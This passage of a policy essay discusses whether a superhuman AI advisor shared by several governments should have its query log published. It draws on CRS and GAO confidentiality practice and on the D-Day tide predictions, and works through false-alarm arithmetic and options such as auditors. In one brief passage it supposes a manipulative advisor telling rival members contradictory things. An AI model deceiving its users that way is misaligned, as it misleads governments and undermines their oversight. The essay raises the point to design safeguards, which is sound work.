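The US Congress has two research bodies with different rules about disclosing who asked what. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) writes general reports for all legislators and confidential memoranda for individual ones. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes, often at the request of a legislator or committee.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) promises legislators on its website that they can explore issues or "float an unusual idea" without disclosure. The Federation of American Scientists (2015), which has long monitored government secrecy, agrees with the principle, arguing that confidentiality lets legislators consider unpopular ideas without committing themselves too early. Government Executive's *Leaked CRS Memo Rekindles Debate on Protecting Lawmaker Confidentiality* (2015) reports that when an agency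 refused to give CRS data unless it learned which legislator wanted them, CRS's director told staff never to reveal the name without the legislator's permission.

CRS staff also may not give other legislators a copy of a confidential memorandum, even after the legislator who requested it has made it public. They have to write a new answer, without confirming or denying that CRS wrote the first. Steven Aftergood of the Federation called this overkill, and it is hard to see what secret it protects once the memorandum is public. But the practice is sensible for questions that are still private, because a second legislator can get an answer without learning that anyone else has asked.

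The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Policy Concerning the Distribution of CRS Written Products to the Public* (1999) predicted that if even the general reports became public, legislators would make more confidential requests so that they could think about a proposal before they had to answer questions on it. Analysts would then do the same work several times. CRS was defending its own arrangements, so this is weak evidence. Congress opened the general reports to the public in 2018 but kept the individual memoranda confidential.

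GAO's 2017 protocols are much more open. If a legislator, agency or journalist asks about work in progress, GAO discloses who requested it, its objectives and its methods, except for classified work and investigations. Every congressional office can read the key questions behind active, non-sensitive projects on an internal network. The requesting legislator can hold back the finished report for up to 30 days, so rival legislators may briefly know the question and who asked it while only the asker has the full answer. This is the nearest thing to questions-only publication in regular use, though GAO eventually publishes most of its answers.

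GAO's openness has limits too. It generally doesn't release request letters, and GAO's *FOIA Requests* explains that it withholds records of work done for a legislator unless the legislator agrees to their release. The protocols don't give a specific reason for disclosing requesters' names, although they list accountability among GAO's core values. GAO probably also has a practical reason, because it needs information from the agencies it audits and they will want to know who requested the audit.

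Naming the asker can also give an agency an excuse to withhold information. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026) reports that some agencies have denied GAO access on the grounds that the request came from a ranking member, the senior minority-party legislator on a committee. A lawyer for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dismissed one study as the work of "hyper-partisan" Democrats, and GAO had to rely on court filings and press releases for it. These agencies might have found another excuse if GAO had kept the requesters' names secret. GAO also had trouble getting information from the Education Department under President Biden.

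GAO's openness probably does legislators little harm, because they can take questions they want kept private to CRS. Members who share an advisor would have no such choice if the same rule applied to every question.

### The case for each rule

Nobody has tried these rules on a shared advisor, so the case for each rests on argument.

Publishing only the questions keeps dangerous answers out of the log, and it is most useful against a member that wants help with an attack. If the member asks, the others may get weeks of warning. If it is afraid to ask, it has to plan without superhuman advice. This deterrence could work even if the other members were bad at interpreting questions, because the planner couldn't count on them to misread its own. If the log were open to the public, citizens could also see what their governments used the advisor for.

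Full publication would let members compare answers. If the answers stay secret, a manipulative advisor could tell one member that its neighbour is arming and tell the neighbour that it has nothing to fear, and neither would notice. Published answers can also reassure members. If the coastal state's neighbours could read that closing the strait would ruin that state, they would worry less about its questions on fog and insurance. If the advisor refused to explain pathogens to anyone, the most serious objection to publishing answers would no longer apply, though forecasts would still be a problem.

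Confidentiality protects questions about compromise as well as war. Suppose a government in a dispute over five islands wonders whether it could manage without two of them. A rival that reads the question will demand at least two islands. So the government doesn't ask, and may go on risking a war over islands it could do without. A superhuman advisor might be more useful for questions like this than for any military plan, and publishing only the questions would discourage them as strongly as it discourages questions about war.

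### Replay

A question is easiest to replay when it is self-contained. Any member can ask which weeks of spring have the thickest fog and get the same answer the coastal state got.

Publishing only the questions doesn't reliably stop dangerous knowledge from spreading among the members. If the advisor tells one member how to make a pathogen, the others can learn how by asking the same question. The advisor could refuse to answer the second member, but an answer too dangerous for the second was probably too dangerous for the first.

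A question full of private context is harder for readers to reuse for their own purposes, but it exposes the asker. Rivals could repeat the coastal state's diesel question word for word and get a rationing plan made for that state, perhaps including which industries would go short of diesel first. A member can prevent this only by putting the context where other members can't read it, such as in an unpublished attachment. The log would then contain questions such as "How can we improve the attached plan?", from which other members would get no warning.

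A quota would limit replay. With 12 members asking 20 questions a month each, every member would see 220 questions from the others and could repeat at most 20, and only if it asked none of its own. But members would repeat the most important questions, and allies could divide these among themselves. The log would also show the repeated questions, but they would reveal little, since any curious reader might repeat an alarming question.

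If repeated questions were banned, a member could keep the others from asking about any strait or vaccine by asking about every one first. The advisor could probably recognise a reworded question, but it would have trouble telling whether a member wanted a rival's answer or had the same problem itself.

### Position Z

Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the British navy had to get tide predictions from Arthur Doodson in Liverpool without telling him where the landings would be (Parker, 2011, *The tide predictions for D-Day*). The landing craft had to arrive soon after low water, so that demolition teams could clear the obstacles on the beaches before the tide covered them.

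The tide at any place is the sum of many regular cycles. Each cycle has a size and a timing, which form a pair of harmonic constants. Doodson set these constants on a brass machine of gears and pulleys, which added the cycles and drew the tide curve. On 9 October 1943 William Farquharson, the navy's superintendent of tides, sent him 11 pairs of constants for "Position Z" and asked for hourly water heights for four months from 1 April 1944. He wrote, "The place is nameless and the constants inferred".

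Years later Doodson admitted that he had guessed Normandy from the constants. The machine needed only a description of the place's tides, but to an expert that description identified the place almost as well as its name would have. The British had constants for Le Havre and Cherbourg, the ports on either side of the beaches, and Parker thinks Farquharson probably adapted Le Havre's. The letter also showed which months mattered, that the request was urgent and that the navy had very little data.

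Doodson worked for the Allies, so his guess did no harm. If the letter had appeared in a log that Germany could read, a German tide expert might have made the same guess. Germany also had tide-predicting machines, so the expert could have used one to answer the same question and learn when the water would be low. The Admiralty stopped publishing tide tables that might help the Germans, and an interview in The Maritime Executive's *How Tide Predictions Made D-Day Possible* describes how people working on the predictions kept them secret to avoid revealing where the next attack might come.

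A member could sometimes ask a shared advisor for a method instead, and apply it privately. If the navy had not already known how to predict tides, it could have asked how to do it from any set of constants, then used the Normandy ones without showing them to anyone. Rivals who repeated the question would have learned only the method. This works when the member has the skill and machinery to do the rest itself. A government that needed the advisor because its own experts couldn't solve the problem would have to hand over the constants.

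### Why defenders disclose more

Churchill asked about tides too. On 26 June 1940, expecting a German invasion, he wanted a chart of tides and moons for the next six weeks and the days most favourable for a landing from the sea. A German planner would have asked for almost the same thing, and no reader of a log without names could have told the defender from the attacker. If the log had named Churchill, Germany would have learned that he thought an invasion might be only weeks away.

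Publication would probably hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker can ask about someone else's harbour and switch to another harbour or month if the others notice, while a defender has to describe its own harbour, which may take years to make safe. If the coastal state's refinery can't survive an attack in March, it probably still can't in April, even with the advisor's recommendations.

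The harm would also be greater for some defenders than for others. A country with 30 refineries gives away little by asking about one, but a country with two exposes half of its refineries. Rich members could keep their worst weaknesses out of the log by asking their own experts and AI systems about them. Poorer members, who would need the advisor most, would have to choose between asking in public and not asking.

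### The advisor as a reader of its own log

The advisor might interpret the log better than any intelligence service. A member could ask it to infer a rival's plans from the rival's last 200 questions. Under questions-only publication, that request would also appear in the log, and the rival would see that it was under suspicion. A member with good AI systems of its own could do the same analysis without revealing it, so a log open to everyone would still favour the members with the best private tools.

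Asking the advisor to interpret the log is also an easy way to replay the questions. To interpret 200 questions, the advisor may need to work out roughly what the rival learned from the answers, and it can do this by answering the questions again. A member could then get the substance of 200 withheld answers with one question from the quota. Using a separate copy of the advisor that had never seen the original answers wouldn't help, because the copy could produce them just as easily. The members would have to forbid the advisor to use any answer when it interprets the log, and it's not clear how they could check that it complied.

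They could also have the advisor give every member the same interpretation of the published questions at the same time, which would be fairer. But governments might trust that interpretation too readily, since even a superhuman advisor would have little record of which past questions had been innocent.

### One thousand questions

Even a good reader would raise many false alarms, because hostile questions would be rare. Suppose ten of the 1,000 questions in the log come from a member preparing an attack, and the reader flags 90% of the hostile questions and 5% of the 990 innocent ones. On average, that gives nine correct flags and 49.5 false ones, so only about 15% of the flags are correct.

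The result depends on assumptions that nobody can check yet. The first row of this table gives the figures above, and each of the other rows changes one of those figures.

| Case | Hostile questions flagged | Innocent questions flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% hostile, 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Only 0.1% hostile | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| False alarms cut to 0.5% | 9 | 5 | 65% |
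| Planners disguise questions, halving detection | 4.5 | 49.5 | 8% |

Cutting false alarms helps far more than catching the tenth hostile question would, though decoys would make it harder.

Grouping flags by member looks more promising, but it would be reliable only if false alarms were spread evenly. In that case, if 12 members asked equal shares of the 1,000 questions, each would ask about 83. An innocent member would collect about four false flags, while a member that had asked all ten hostile questions would stand out with about 13 flags. In practice, false alarms would be uneven. A transport ministry reviewing its emergency plans might ask ten alarming questions in two weeks, so an innocent member would often look hostile in the log just for being careful.

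Whether 15% is good enough depends on what members do with a flag. At 20 questions a month each, the 12 members would produce about 14 flags a month. If each flag led to a discreet phone call, about 12 of the calls would be unnecessary, which seems acceptable for two real warnings. If each flag led a neighbour to move troops, 12 false alarms would be far too many. The member under suspicion would see the troops and ask the advisor how to defend itself, and readers would flag those questions too. The KGB's RYAN operation got caught in a similar feedback loop with far fewer readers.

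### Four repairs

The members could try to keep the warnings while reducing the damage by removing names, publishing only topics, delaying release or limiting who reads the log. The ratings below are judgements, since nobody has measured these effects for an advisor.

| Version of the log | Replay | Weak points | Early warning | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full questions, at once | Easy | Exposed | Possible, with many false alarms | Good |
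| Names removed | Easy | Partly hidden | Of a plan, but not whose | Poor |
| Topics only | Mostly prevented | Mostly hidden | Only of surges in interest | Poor |
| One-year delay | Too late for many questions | Hidden at first | Almost none | Good, but late |
| Members only | Easy | Hidden only from outsiders | As with full questions | Among members only |
| Auditor only | Prevented | Hidden from rivals | Depends on the auditor | Depends on the auditor |

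Removing names would make readers judge a question by its content, which might have spared GAO some of its trouble with agencies. But with a dozen members, the content often identifies the asker, as the constants did for Position Z, and so does a recognisable style of asking, like that of the Abwehr's stations. Successfully hiding the asker would weaken deterrence. It might also be dangerous, because a warning that somebody was planning a blockade could turn every member against the one they usually suspect.

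Publishing only the topics of questions would remove the wording needed for replay. Readers could still get a rough picture of a member's priorities, for example by noticing that its questions about shipping had tripled since January. But they could not tell whether those questions concerned a safety review or a blockade, just as readers of the imaginary breast cancer entry could not tell which drug was on trial. A clerk or the advisor would have to assign the topics from a fixed list, because some members would otherwise follow Merck's example and file everything under "research".

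A delay would let members repair a weakness before their rivals heard of it. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. But repairing some weaknesses takes much longer than preparing an attack. A delay long enough to protect the northern refinery would be far too long to warn anyone about the strait. Members would also ask for exceptions. Krleža-Jerić's objection to delays in trial registers would apply here, because somebody would have to approve each reason for withholding and decide when it expired.

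One advantage of delayed over immediate release is that, once the events are over, analysts could compare what each member asked with what it went on to do, and gradually learn how often innocent members ask alarming questions. This record would be less useful if members altered their questions because they expected publication, but a delay of several years would probably reduce that temptation.

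Showing the log only to members is roughly what GAO does with its internal network. This would keep the questions from speculators, criminals and countries outside the arrangement, but not from other members, who may be the readers a member fears most. The public would no longer see what governments ask. A dozen governments would also find it hard to keep the log from leaking. CRS's confidentiality policy leaked within weeks of reaching its staff.

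An independent auditor could do more than the other members because it might also read the answers and the private context. To find out whether the coastal state was planning a blockade or reviewing its emergency plans, it could ask the transport ministry for the review, and tell the neighbours only if the ministry had no good explanation. This would resolve most of the 49.5 false alarms privately. The drug industry similarly proposed letting only the WHO or journal editors see sensitive items, but critics rejected this because patients and researchers needed the information themselves. Members of a shared advisor, however, mainly need to know whether anyone is preparing to harm them, and an auditor could tell them that without passing on the questions.

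This arrangement is weak because it depends entirely on the auditor. The auditor would hold a very valuable collection of secrets, and the breaches at Google and the American telephone companies suggest that well-funded intruders might reach them. A powerful member might also pressure the auditor to stay silent. The members could make this harder by appointing auditors from several countries and letting any one of them raise an alarm, but each additional auditor could also leak the secrets.

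Some of the repairs would work better together. Auditors could read every question immediately, members could see monthly counts by topic, and the full questions could be published after ten years. Members would depend on the auditors to warn them. But a government could ask about its refinery or its islands without telling its rivals, and one tempted to ask about closing the strait would know that the auditors would read the question.
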